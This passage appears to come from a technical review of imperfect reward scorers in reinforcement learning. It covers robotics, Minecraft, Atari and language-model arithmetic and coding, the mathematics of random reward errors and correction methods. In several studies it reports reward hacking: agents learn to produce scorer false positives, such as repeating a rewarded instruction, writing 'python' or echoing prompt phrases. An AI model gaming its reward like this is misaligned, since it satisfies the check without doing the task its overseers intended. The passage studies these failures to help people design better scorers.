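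This matters in circular tasks, such as one test in which the agent has to move clockwise round a ring. Any score assigned to single positions returns to its starting value after a full lap, so DELTA would give no total reward for the lap, while a direct comparison can reward every step. With both small models, agents reached 95% at milking, 70% at shearing, 52% at hunting cows and 85% against spiders. These figures come from only five test episodes for each of three seeds.

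Robotics has moved in the same direction with *progress models*, which estimate how far an attempt has got. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) describes several forms, such as a percentage estimated from a video or a comparison of two attempts. *TOPReward* (2026) derives its estimate from the probabilities that a video-language model assigns to words, so the model doesn't have to write out accurate numbers. *Event2Reward* (2026) trains on events in successful and failed runs. If a robot drops an object and picks it up again, the estimate has to be lower just after the drop than before it or after the recovery.

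In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested whether progress is a better target for a learned scorer than success. They trained one model to predict success or failure from a video of a simulated robot, and others to predict progress, either on a continuous scale or in five steps. Policies trained on the progress scores learned almost as well as those trained on the exact success signal, and much better than those trained on the learned success score.

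In the same simulations, more accurate scorers produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. Lee and colleagues then trained a real robot arm on two tasks. The scorers rated each episode from 1 to 5 at the end, so the robot could not collect reward by holding still in a promising position. The table shows success over 20 trials per task.

| Source of reward | Place toy monkey on towel | Open drawer |
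|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

RoboReward 8B is an open model that Lee and colleagues trained for this purpose, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 is a Google model for robotics. In a test on 2,831 recorded episodes, their scores were off by an average of 0.67 and 0.91 points, respectively. On the monkey task, this gap of about a quarter of a point accompanied a difference between 50% and 10%. Accuracy also varied widely between robots and camera angles. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, was off by 0.40 points on one set of recordings and by 1.49 on another. Anyone choosing a scorer should therefore test it on recordings of their own task.

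A scorer also needs failures in its training data, but most recordings of robots show successes. Lee and colleagues created failed examples from successful ones by cutting videos short or changing the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot counts as a failure if the instruction was to clean the pot. Without these examples, the average error of their smaller model rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points.

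The same method works for agents that operate a computer. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents*, had GPT-5.2 write instructions that suited what was on the screen but not what the user went on to do. They trained a scorer that sees only the instruction and a video of the screen. It judged 84.7% of test videos correctly and accepted 87.7% of the true successes, compared with 75.0% and 66.5% for GPT-5.2. If half of the test videos were successes, both models wrongly accepted 16% to 18% of the failures, and the new scorer's advantage came almost entirely from rejecting fewer successes.

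Other designers reduce false positives by withholding the reward when the score is uncertain. *RARM* (2026) estimates progress by matching clips of the robot's attempt to a reference video, and gives no reward if the match is uncertain. The floor in MineCLIP's DIRECT formula served a similar purpose, but it only removed scores no better than chance.

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a stricter cutoff in *VLAW*. They trained a robot partly on imagined episodes, which a video model generates by predicting what the cameras would show after each action. The scorer is Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model that they trained further on real episodes labelled as successes or failures. It takes 16 frames of an episode and answers yes or no to whether the robot completed the task. Because it answered "yes" for too many failures, they counted an episode as a success only if the model gave "yes" a probability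 above 0.8. They tested both rules against human labels on 40 episodes, 22 successes and 18 failures.

| | Plain answer | "Yes" above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Successes accepted | 15 | 10 |
| Successes rejected | 7 | 12 |
| Failures accepted | 8 | 2 |
| Failures rejected | 10 | 16 |
| False positive rate | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| False negative rate | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| J | 0.24 | 0.34 |

The stricter rule rejects more than half of the true successes, but this does little harm here because the robot learns only by imitating accepted episodes, and the video model can easily generate more to replace the rejected successes. The share of failures among the accepted episodes matters most, and it fell from 8 in 23 to 2 in 12. These rates are rough because they come from so few examples.

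This stricter cutoff would be a poor way to estimate the success rate. It gave 30% on a sample where the true rate was 55%. The plain answers gave 57.5%, because their false positives and false negatives nearly cancelled out.

Two rounds of training raised the robot's average success rate on five tasks from 46.0% to 86.8%. Imitating only its real successes, without the imagined episodes, raised the rate to 75.2%.

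## Predicting what random reward errors do to learning

Guo and colleagues' robot improved even though its scorer had a J of only 0.34. A short calculation, which assumes that all errors are random, shows why a robot can still learn from such a poor scorer and how much the errors should slow learning.

### From error rates to the size of an update

Let r* be the true reward, 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and let r be the reward that the scorer gives. A failure earns 1 with a probability equal to the false positive rate (FPR). A success earns 1 with a probability of one minus the false negative rate (FNR), which is the same as FPR + J. One equation covers both cases:

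E[r | r*] = FPR + J · r*

The scorer in the 100-episode example has an FPR of 0.20 and a J of 0.70, so the average reward is 0.20 for a failure and 0.90 for a success.

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. If the agent truly succeeds at rate s, the mean is FPR + J · s on average, and the subtraction leaves

(FPR + J · r*) − (FPR + J · s) = J · (r* − s)

Subtracting the mean reward cancels the constant and leaves the remaining signal multiplied by J. Suppose the agent succeeds 25% of the time. After the subtraction, a perfect scorer would give a success +0.75 and a failure −0.25. The scorer in the example gives them +0.525 and −0.175 on average, so the gap between success and failure falls from 1 to 0.70.

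GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. For a reward of 0 or 1, this is √(m(1 − m)), where m is the measured success rate. With a perfect scorer, m is 0.25, the standard deviation is 0.433 and the gap becomes 1/0.433, or about 2.31. With the example's scorer, m is 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.25 = 0.375, the standard deviation is 0.484 and the gap becomes 0.70/0.484, or about 1.45. The errors therefore shrink the gap by 37% after normalization, compared with 30% before, because they also increase the standard deviation.

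El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) proved the matching result for the update in *Noise-corrected GRPO*. On any one question, random errors multiply the average update by J times the ratio of the rewards' true standard deviation to the observed one. If J is positive, the average update points in the same direction as it would with a perfect scorer, but it is usually shorter. In Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the factor is J.

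### Learning, standstill and collapse

Rad and colleagues used the normalized gap to predict a whole training run. If x is the share of attempts that fail, it changes over time at the rate

dx/dt = −η · (J/σ) · [x(1 − x)]²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. J is the only term on the right that can be negative, so its sign decides the direction. Failures become rarer if J is positive and more common if J is negative. If J is zero, the policy drifts without improving.

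The last term is zero for an agent that always fails, no matter which scorer is used. MineDojo's cow-milking agents had this problem when they received only the exact success signal, even though J was 1.

In this model, random errors change how fast a policy learns but not what it eventually learns, as long as J is positive and nothing else limits learning. Rad and colleagues estimate that training takes roughly twice as many steps when J is 0.5.

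They tested the prediction on Python programming problems with Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model that solved 12.8% of the validation problems at the start. They treated the unit tests' verdicts as correct, flipped some at random during training, and measured success with the original verdicts. Each figure is an average of five runs.

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved after training |
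|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.2% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |

All three predicted outcomes appear. In the row with a J of 0.7, which has the same error rates as the 100-episode example, training produced a gain of 5.8 points, compared with 8.0 with a perfect scorer. The runs went through the training problems only twice, which is too short to show whether the noisy runs would eventually catch up.

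### Why false positives can cost more

Two rows in the table have a J of 0.3, but the model learned less when all the errors were false positives. Rad and colleagues connect this to a prediction that, late in training, failures decline faster if the scorer makes no false negatives. That prediction would favour the scorer with only false positives, the opposite of what they observed. It also applies to a policy that rarely fails, and theirs still failed more than 80% of the time.

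The normalized gap explains the result better. At a true success rate of 12.8%, the scorer with only false negatives passes about 4% of answers, which gives a standard deviation of 0.19 and a gap of 1.56. The scorer with only false positives passes 74%, which gives a standard deviation of 0.44 and a gap of 0.68.

These figures assume large groups, but Rad and colleagues used groups of eight. With only false negatives, nearly three quarters of such groups would contain no accepted answer and so produce no update. Allowing for this narrows the gaps to about 0.75 and 0.60, which fits the modest difference in the table.

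The same formula predicts that false positives slow learning more than false negatives when the agent's true success rate is below 50%, and less when it is above 50%.

*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports another comparison at equal J. A model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 48.4% on six benchmarks after training with clean rewards, 47.8% with a false negative rate of 10%, and 46.8% with a false positive rate of 10%. If the training problems were about as hard as the benchmarks, the formula predicts almost no difference between the two error types at the average success rate, so it may not fully explain the gap. Problems that the model never solves could contribute, because false negatives have no effect on them, while false positives reward arbitrary wrong answers.

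### How much random error training can absorb

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each. The model wrote 16 programs per problem, and the reward was the share of tests that a program passed. In the main experiment, each time a problem came up, they decided at random whether to reverse the test results for all 16 programs together. They scored the model on 90 other problems using the correct test results, and its score before training was 0.487.

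| Groups reversed | J | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.900 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.894 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.896 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.880 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.817 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.599 |

The loss was small at reversal rates up to 30%, though the true loss could be larger. At 20%, the 95% interval for the late-training difference extends from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The improvement at 50% doesn't contradict the theory, because the reward also included a penalty for answers without a code block, and the reversals didn't change this penalty.

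Reversing individual programs lowered the best score more than reversing whole groups. With 10% of programs reversed, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 in the matching comparison for whole groups, although J is 0.8 for both. GLM4 9B, a model from another family, showed a similar difference. Most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs.

Normalization is a likely reason. Reversing all the rewards in a group flips the sign of every advantage but leaves the standard deviation unchanged. If this happens with probability p, the average update is the clean update multiplied by exactly 1 − 2p, which is J. Reversing the rewards of individual programs instead can rank a wrong program above a right one in the same group, and it also changes the standard deviation.

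Plesner and colleagues also varied the two error rates separately, but this experiment cannot show which kind of error is worse. For each group, one random draw determined whether all the successes were rejected, and another determined whether all the failures were accepted. When only one of these happens, every program gets the same reward and the group produces no update. With error rates of 0.10 and 0.20, 72% of groups produce the correct update, 2% produce the reverse and 26% produce none. Swapping the two rates gives the same percentages.

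Gupta and Joshi cite Plesner and colleagues as advising designers to put precision first, avoiding false positives even if that means more false negatives. In the current version of the paper, Plesner and colleagues no longer claim a general preference.

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, found similar tolerance in mathematics when they trained with PPO and reversed the rewards for all answers to some of the questions. Gupta and Joshi report that with rewards reversed on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 75.85% under clean rewards. The model made 95% of the clean improvement even though J was only 0.2. With rewards reversed on 50% of questions, it did not learn.

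Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when rewards were reversed on 30% of questions, although the resulting J of 0.4 predicts only slower learning. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that a model tolerates bad rewards better on tasks it is already good at. Qwen2.5-7B kept a reasonable score in mathematics even when the rewards were unrelated to correctness, but Llama-3.1-8B did not improve meaningfully.

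Gupta and Joshi describe a case in which random rewards, for which J is 0, raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. One explanation is that the model had already seen the benchmark, since it could complete 54.6% of the problems word for word when given the first 60% of each. Another is that the limit PPO and GRPO place on each update favours behaviours the model already has. Whatever the cause, improvement on a familiar benchmark does not prove that the reward was informative.

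### When random errors lower the final score

El Mansouri and colleagues found much larger drops in accuracy. They used Dr. GRPO to train small models on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and flipped rewards at random. The table gives final accuracy in percent, with and without a correction for the reward errors.

| J (FPR, FNR) | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-0.6B, corrected | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B, corrected |
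|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (0, 0) | 74.33 | n/a | 65.69 | n/a |
| 0.8 (0.05, 0.15) | 71.11 | 71.78 | 60.11 | 70.55 |
| 0.7 (0.10, 0.20) | 69.40 | 71.17 | 59.84 | 71.04 |
| 0.5 (0.20, 0.30) | 65.92 | 70.58 | 52.99 | 68.51 |
| 0.3 (0.30, 0.40) | 62.21 | 68.31 | 50.18 | 54.66 |
| 0.1 (0.40, 0.50) | 48.38 | 56.34 | 34.98 | 38.53 |

On harder mathematics problems, a J of 0.3 cost Qwen3-4B 27 points but Llama-3.2-3B only 0.2.

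Differences in training length probably explain part of the disagreement with Plesner and colleagues. Their model saw each problem about 33 times in 260 rounds, so fresh random errors had many chances to average out. Rad and colleagues stopped after two passes, and El Mansouri and colleagues also trained for a fixed number of passes, so a policy that learned more slowly would be further behind when training stopped.

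El Mansouri and colleagues also used a *KL penalty*, which grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the original model. The policy stops improving when the pull of the penalty balances the push of the reward. Random errors weaken the push, so the balance comes at a lower success rate. In their analysis, the final success rate s satisfies

log(s / (1 − s)) = log(s₀ / (1 − s₀)) + J / (β · σ)

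where s₀ is the success rate before training, β is the weight of the penalty and σ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards at the end. Suppose s₀ is 25% and β is 2, a heavy penalty. A perfect scorer takes the policy to about 48%, and the scorer from the 100-episode example takes it to about 40%. Longer training would not close this gap. With a light enough penalty, both rates approach 100%.

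Rad and colleagues derive the same kind of balance point, so in their theory, errors can affect the final result when there is a penalty. They set the penalty to zero in their experiments, as Plesner and colleagues did in theirs.

A third difference is that El Mansouri and colleagues' main experiments did not limit how far each update could move the policy. Gupta and Joshi note that restoring this limit in a short test raised the score with uncorrected errors by about 6 points. The losses in the table therefore come partly from the training set-up, and J alone would not have predicted them.

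### Correcting for known error rates

Anyone who knows the error rates can compensate for them. Cai and colleagues tested two ways. Their *backward correction* solves the first equation of this section for the true reward:

corrected reward = (r − FPR) / J

With the example's scorer, an accepted attempt gets a reward of 0.80/0.70 = 1.14 and a rejected one gets −0.20/0.70 = −0.29. A true success is accepted 90% of the time, so its average reward is 0.90 × 1.14 − 0.10 × 0.29 = 1. A failure's average reward, calculated the same way, is 0. The method requires both error rates, and it becomes unstable when J is small because dividing by J also magnifies the randomness in the rewards.

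Ordinary GRPO would cancel this correction, because subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation removes any shift or rescaling applied equally to all the rewards in the group. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected values directly in the update. El Mansouri and colleagues either use Dr. GRPO or divide by an estimate of the true standard deviation. In Dr. GRPO, the correction multiplies every advantage by 1/J, which is equivalent to giving the reward more weight relative to the KL penalty.

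The *forward correction* needs only the false negative rate. It weights an accepted attempt by that rate and a rejected attempt by that rate minus one, which gives 0.10 and −0.90 for the example's scorer. The average weight is then 0.90 × 0.10 − 0.10 × 0.90 = 0 for a true success and 0.20 × 0.10 − 0.80 × 0.90 = −0.70 for a failure. On average, the update leaves successes alone and makes failures less likely, so it moves in the correct direction at 0.70 of full strength. The false positive rate affects only that strength, so the method doesn't need it.

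Both weights are the observed reward minus 0.90. If errors are purely random, the correction changes the size and variability of the updates but not the average direction of learning. A group with no accepted answers still produces an update, whereas GRPO would skip it.

Cai and colleagues estimate the false negative rate during training by sending a random sample of rejected answers to a small judge. Suppose a rule checker accepts 450 answers and rejects 550, and the judge overturns 5 of 55 sampled rejections. That suggests 50 wrong rejections in total, so the estimated rate is 50/(450 + 50), or 0.10. The estimate assumes that the judge is right and that the checker never accepts a wrong answer.

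With this estimate, the forward correction raised the average score of four models by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the rule checker alone.

In a formula from El Mansouri and colleagues, the number of labelled examples needed for a correction grows with 1/J². Estimating J within 20% at 95% confidence takes about 450 labelled successes and 450 labelled failures for a scorer with a J of 0.70. It would take about 3,900 of each for one of their reward models for code, which had a J of only 0.24.

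When El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the error rates of real reward models for mathematics, the correction added 2 to 7 points with Dr. GRPO. For the code reward model, it added 1.5 points to one policy and 0.1 to another. Even with exact error rates, it recovered only 8 of the 26 points that Qwen3-0.6B had lost at a J of 0.1. Some corrected Llama runs scored higher than the run with clean rewards, which the researchers suggest may be a regularizing effect.

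These corrections adapt an older method from *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2018), which works for rewards with any number of levels. The method uses a *confusion matrix*, which gives the probability of observing each reward level for each true level. From this matrix, it calculates substitute rewards whose averages equal the true rewards. With two levels, this gives the backward correction. A continuous score has to be divided into bands first. Narrower bands lose less detail but leave more probabilities to estimate.

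*The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extends the approach to continuous rewards and to errors that change which policy earns the most. With a yes-or-no reward and constant error rates, errors change the top-earning policy only if J is negative.

### Errors that depend on what the agent does

All these calculations use the same false positive rate for every failure. A learned scorer on a creative task rarely has a single rate, because its score depends on what the agent did.

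Suppose an agent that fails to build a house leaves either a hollow box, which the scorer passes 10% of the time, or a wall that fills the screen, which it passes 50% of the time. If three quarters of the failures are boxes, the false positive rate is 0.20. With a false negative rate of 0.10, J is 0.70, as before. If the agent truly succeeds in 5% of episodes, the average reward is 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.235. Walls receive an average reward of 0.50, which is higher, so training makes them more common, even though the formula gives every failure a negative advantage.

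The backward correction would not prevent this. It would give a wall an average reward of (0.50 − 0.20)/0.70 = 0.43, when the true value is 0. The correction also needs labelled successes and failures, which only people can supply on a creative task.

Cai and colleagues tested a milder violation, in which the false negative rate was 0.05 for answers in some formats and 0.45 for others. J was positive for both, but uncorrected training lowered the model's average score from 20.3% to 17.6%. Training with the corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%, so they can work when the assumption is somewhat wrong. However, Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed, even with the true error rates, when the reference answers were mistakes the model tended to make.

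The effect of reward errors also depends on whether they repeat. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* points out that most experiments with random errors draw new ones on every attempt, so they average out. But a leaky test accepts the same wrong program every time, so repeated attempts don't cancel the error.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was 0.871, close to the 0.900 from real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy's score peaked at 0.704 and then declined, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. Both judges recognised more than 90% of the passing results, but the smaller one mistook more failures for passes. These were single runs, and they do not show whether the policy had learned to exploit particular mistakes.

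## Finding the failures that a scorer rewards

An agent can learn to cause a scorer's systematic errors but not its random ones. The Minecraft agent looked at the sky instead of hunting chickens because its scorer rewarded looking at the sky. Anyone who trains on an estimated reward therefore needs to know which failures the scorer rewards and which of those the agent can produce.

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) trained agents in three games with rewards from vision-language models. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game, the player crosses rooms full of traps to collect keys and treasure. In Minigrid, the agent has to touch objects in several rooms in a set order. Crafter is a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. All three games give rewards so rarely that an agent may never find one by chance, so the researchers supplied a list of instructions, such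 as "climb down the middle ladder", and a scorer rewarded the agent for following the current one.

The researchers tested two scorers. Pixl2R uses only the latest frame, and a variant of ELLM uses a stretch of recent play. Both use CLIP, fine-tuned on expert play from the same games, and reward the similarity between the agent's play and the instruction. For comparison, the researchers trained an agent with DEIR, which rewards reaching unfamiliar situations and does not use the instructions. Each score below combines the success rates on all the sub-tasks in a game.

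| Reward added to the game's own | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter | Average difference from DEIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty (DEIR) | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 | n/a |
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 | −28% |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 | −49% |
| ELLM variant | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 | −41% |

The agents with a vision-language reward did worse than both the agent rewarded only for novelty and the agent with no added reward. The differences are large in Minigrid and small in Montezuma. In Crafter, the poor result is partly due to the instructions, which were a fixed list of steps towards mining a diamond. They didn't cover what to do when a zombie attacks, so even a perfect scorer would sometimes have rewarded the wrong behaviour.

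### Why half-finished attempts score well

A failed attempt can get a high similarity score because it can still have a lot in common with its instruction. An agent that only picks up the tool matches half of "pick up a tool, then fix a machine". An agent that does maintenance on a machine before turning it off matches every word of "turn off the machinery, then perform maintenance", but in a dangerous order. CLIP can miss this error because the lists of numbers it compares retain little information about order. A small difference in wording can also change the result a lot while changing the score very little, as with "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill".

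Huang and colleagues tested for this by altering matching pairs of clips and instructions so that they no longer matched. They played clips backwards, put "do not" in front of instructions, or joined two clips and then either swapped their order or cut off half of the result. The altered pairs still scored high, even though the researchers had used similar pairs as negative examples in fine-tuning.

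The scorers' rule for moving through the instructions made this worse. A scorer went on to the next instruction once the agent's similarity rewards added up to 2. Four steps at a similarity of 0.5 would be enough, whether or not the agent had done what the instruction asked. In Montezuma, agents collected rewards for easy movements in roughly the right direction instead of well-timed jumps, and even for falling off cliffs. Minigrid also produced many false negatives, which the researchers attribute to its abstract shapes being unlike the pictures CLIP was trained on.

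A test on recorded play would have given little warning. In Crafter, about 98% of the clips that the scorers accepted in such a test were correct, but the recordings came from experts, and an agent in training gets into situations that experts avoid.

### Adding errors to a perfect scorer

To compare the two kinds of error, Huang and colleagues built a scorer that read the agent's progress directly from the game. One version left out a percentage of the rewards for completed sub-tasks. The other gave all those rewards, plus a one-time reward of 0.1 at places covering the same percentage of the map. The agents with missing rewards did better. However, the map has many more places than the game has sub-tasks, so the second version probably added more false rewards than the first removed true ones.

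A second experiment, in three rooms of Montezuma, copied the errors that the similarity scores had made. All the agents also received a novelty reward. The last column measures how much reward each agent collected throughout training, so it is higher for agents that learned quickly.

| Reward added to novelty | Reached the exit | Reward over training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.550 |
| Perfect scorer | 100% | 0.608 |
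| Also pays a little for coming near each target | 73.3% | 0.183 |
| Pays for instructions in any order | 16.7% | 0.051 |

In the bottom row, the agent kept returning to collect the reward for the last instruction, "walk left to the door", although it had no key to open the door. It would have earned more by following all the instructions, but the door reward was close by and the full sequence was long. The agent was still doing this when training ended, despite the novelty reward.

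The agent with only the novelty reward can be seen as having an instruction scorer that rejects everything. It still did much better than the agents whose scorers had false positives. It also jumped straight to a rope, a shortcut that was not in the instructions. An agent with the perfect scorer but no novelty reward also reached the exit, but it learned more slowly (0.287 in the last column).

### The argument that overestimates hurt more

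Huang and colleagues support these results with an argument about *value*, the total future reward that the best policy would collect from a given state. Suppose the only true reward is 1 at the exit, and each step of delay reduces it by 5%. A state five steps from the exit then has a value of 0.95⁵, or 0.77. If the agent is at the door without the key and needs 40 steps to fetch it and reach the exit, the value is only 0.95⁴⁰, or 0.13. A scorer that ignores order treats these two states alike.

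The argument treats the score as a guess h(s) at the true value V*(s). Adding this guess to the reward changes the problem that the agent solves, and the resulting loss, which the researchers call bias, has an upper limit:

bias ≤ (1 − β) · γ · (B₁ + B₂)

Here γ is the discount, 0.95 in the example, and β sets how much the guess counts: fully when β is 0, and not at all when β is 1. B₁ adds up the underestimates, V*(s) − h(s), over the states the best policy would visit. B₂ adds up how far h(s) exceeds the best value available under the changed reward, over the states the agent visits.

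The guess is *pessimistic* if, for every state, it is no higher than the reward for the best next action plus the discounted guess for the state that follows. B₂ is then zero or less, and only B₁ remains. Underestimates increase B₁, but never beyond what it would be if the scorer gave no reward at all. An overestimate can make B₂ positive. Because B₂ depends on where the agent goes, and the agent tends to visit overrated states more often, B₂ then increases further. The proof gives no simple limit for this case.

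This argument does not prove that false positives always do more harm than false negatives, because it compares upper limits on the loss, not the losses themselves. An overestimate on the best policy's route also reduces B₁. The argument assumes that completing an instruction always leaves the game in one of a definite set of states, which is reasonable for "grab the key" but less so for "build an epic house". Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof for scorers that, like the ELLM variant, rate a stretch of play.

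They note that the games they chose had extremely sparse true rewards and long tasks, which may exaggerate the harm from false positives. In other settings, rewarding partly correct attempts may help the agent explore. MineDojo, for example, used a hand-written reward for getting closer to a cow, which the agent couldn't collect by standing still.

### Paying less often

Huang and colleagues propose a remedy called BiMI, which rewards each instruction only once, when the similarity passes a high threshold. They set the threshold so that about 90% of correct example pairs pass. This limits false negatives on clips like the examples, but it doesn't guarantee a low rate of false positives on the agent's own failures.

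BiMI also reduces the reward for an instruction that the scorer accepts suspiciously often:

reward = max(accepted − f, 0)

"Accepted" is 1 or 0, and f is the share of steps in the previous round of play at which the scorer considered the instruction fulfilled. If the scorer saw "climb the ladder" in 30% of all steps, the reward falls from 1 to 0.7. The results for Pixl2R were mixed:

| Reward | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
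|---|---|---|---|
| Original Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Paid once above the threshold | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| BiMI (paid once, minus f) | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| BiMI and novelty | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| Novelty alone | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |

BiMI improved Pixl2R by 67% on average, but almost all of this came from Minigrid. In Crafter, subtracting f lowered the score, because the agent has to drink water repeatedly to survive, and BiMI treats frequent success as a sign of error. The best case for BiMI is Montezuma, where combining it with the novelty reward worked much better than either alone. In Crafter, no combination came close to the novelty reward alone. The ELLM variant gave similar results.

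Newer vision-language models also give rewards before a task is complete. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, to judge whether a simulated robot had completed its task. When the robot was trained to fit a nut onto a peg, the reward rose while the true success rate stayed at zero.

The researchers measured this error before training, using only three successful demonstrations. They cut each one off at every possible point, which gave them many unfinished attempts with known labels. On a task in which the robot moves a can, the model accepted all the finished clips but also 26.1% of the unfinished ones. A second model then rewrote the instruction many times, and the researchers kept the version with the fewest errors, counting each false positive as a hundred false negatives. The new instructions tended to name conditions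 that a camera can confirm, such as a mug being "fully under the coffee machine".

With the new instruction, the false positive rate on the can task fell to zero, but the model accepted only 68.8% of the finished clips. J therefore fell slightly, from 0.74 to 0.69, but the robot learned better. The true false positive rate is probably above zero, because the researchers tested the instruction on the same clips they had used to choose it. Even so, choosing by J alone would have meant keeping the original instruction, which was worse for training, presumably because it accepted half-finished attempts that the robot could easily produce.

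### Delay, plateau and collapse

In a game, it is hard to separate the scorer's errors from everything else that can go wrong. The arithmetic task that Egashira and colleagues used avoids this problem. They inserted one kind of error at a time into a perfect scorer for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and trained two language models for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO. They sorted the runs into types by the true reward:

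- *Delay*: the true reward rises more slowly than with a perfect scorer but ends at a similar level.
- *Plateau*: the true reward rises, then settles at a clearly lower level.
- *Collapse*: the true reward eventually falls, sometimes to almost nothing.

The table shows the percentage of new sums that each model got right after training. Before training, the models got 20.6% and 16.2% right.

| Inserted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Type |
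|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 | n/a |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 | Delay |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 | Delay |
| Rejects right answers in a common notation | 85.2 | 93.0 | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 | Collapse |

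"Similar level" overstates how well OLMo did, since it lost more than 13 points when the scorer rejected half of its right answers. But the systematic false positives did far more damage.

Training plateaued with the scorer that accepted near misses. By about step 50, the model had learned to get close to the right answer, so the scorer passed nearly every wrong answer. Equal rewards produce no update, so the model stopped improving. It did not get worse, because nothing rewarded it for moving away from the right answer.

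False negatives only delayed learning, even when they affected almost every right answer. Egashira and colleagues built a scorer that rejected every answer in English, so nearly all right answers failed at the start. Qwen began to answer in Chinese and then learned arithmetic. OLMo instead filled its answers with repeated English words until the language detector no longer classified them as English. A policy can overcome such false negatives only if it has another way to give a right answer. If a scorer rejected everything in one subject, the model would learn nothing about that subject.

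### Which errors a policy learns to produce

A model can get unearned reward by writing the single word "Certainly" or "python", but "python" led to a collapse and "Certainly" to a plateau. This is because a model that writes "python" goes on to write code and invent its output, while one that starts with "Certainly" usually still does the sum properly.

Egashira and colleagues measure this with the *conditional advantage* of a trigger t:

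C(t) = average of A*(y) over all answers y that contain t

A* is the advantage that a perfect scorer would give the answer. If a model answers a question four times and gets two right, A* is +1 for each right answer and −1 for each wrong one. A phrase that appears in both right answers and one wrong one has a conditional advantage of (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or 0.33. A positive value means that answers with the phrase are better than average.

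They then trained about 60 models, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Every phrase appeared in 5% to 15% of the answers before training. Four of the runs show the pattern:

| Trigger | Share of answers at the start | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
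| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

The first two phrases are part of normal working, so they spread along with right answers until every answer passed and learning stalled. The last two had almost the same conditional advantage but opposite outcomes. "Let me verify" was rare, and the model learned to answer correctly without it before the phrase could spread. "Reason step by", which comes from the prompt, was more than twice as common, and the model ended up repeating the prompt over and over instead of answering.

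How often a trigger appears depends on the policy as well as the scorer. When training started from a model that already had instruction training, the model never wrote "python", and the error that had ruined the other two models did no harm. Some triggers are also hard for a policy to learn to produce. A scorer that accepted any answer within a certain range of lengths mostly caused a delay, unless the range was wide or close to the length the model was already writing.

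This is why a low false positive rate before training is poor protection. The rate reflects only the failures that the untrained policy produces, weighted by how often it produces them. Egashira and colleagues demonstrated this by taking the scorer that accepted near misses and removing half of its range, so that it accepted near misses only above the right answer or only below it. The new scorer accepted strictly fewer wrong answers, yet the models did worse, and training could collapse where the original scorer caused only a plateau. Aiming at the right answer was still a good strategy when the scorer accepted errors on both sides, but the one-sided reward pushed the model to aim too high or too low.

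An error also has to yield enough reward for a model to exploit it. When the "python" error occurred only 80% of the time, Qwen's true reward fell at first but began to recover after about step 100. When it occurred half the time, neither model exploited it, and training was only slightly slower than with a perfect scorer.

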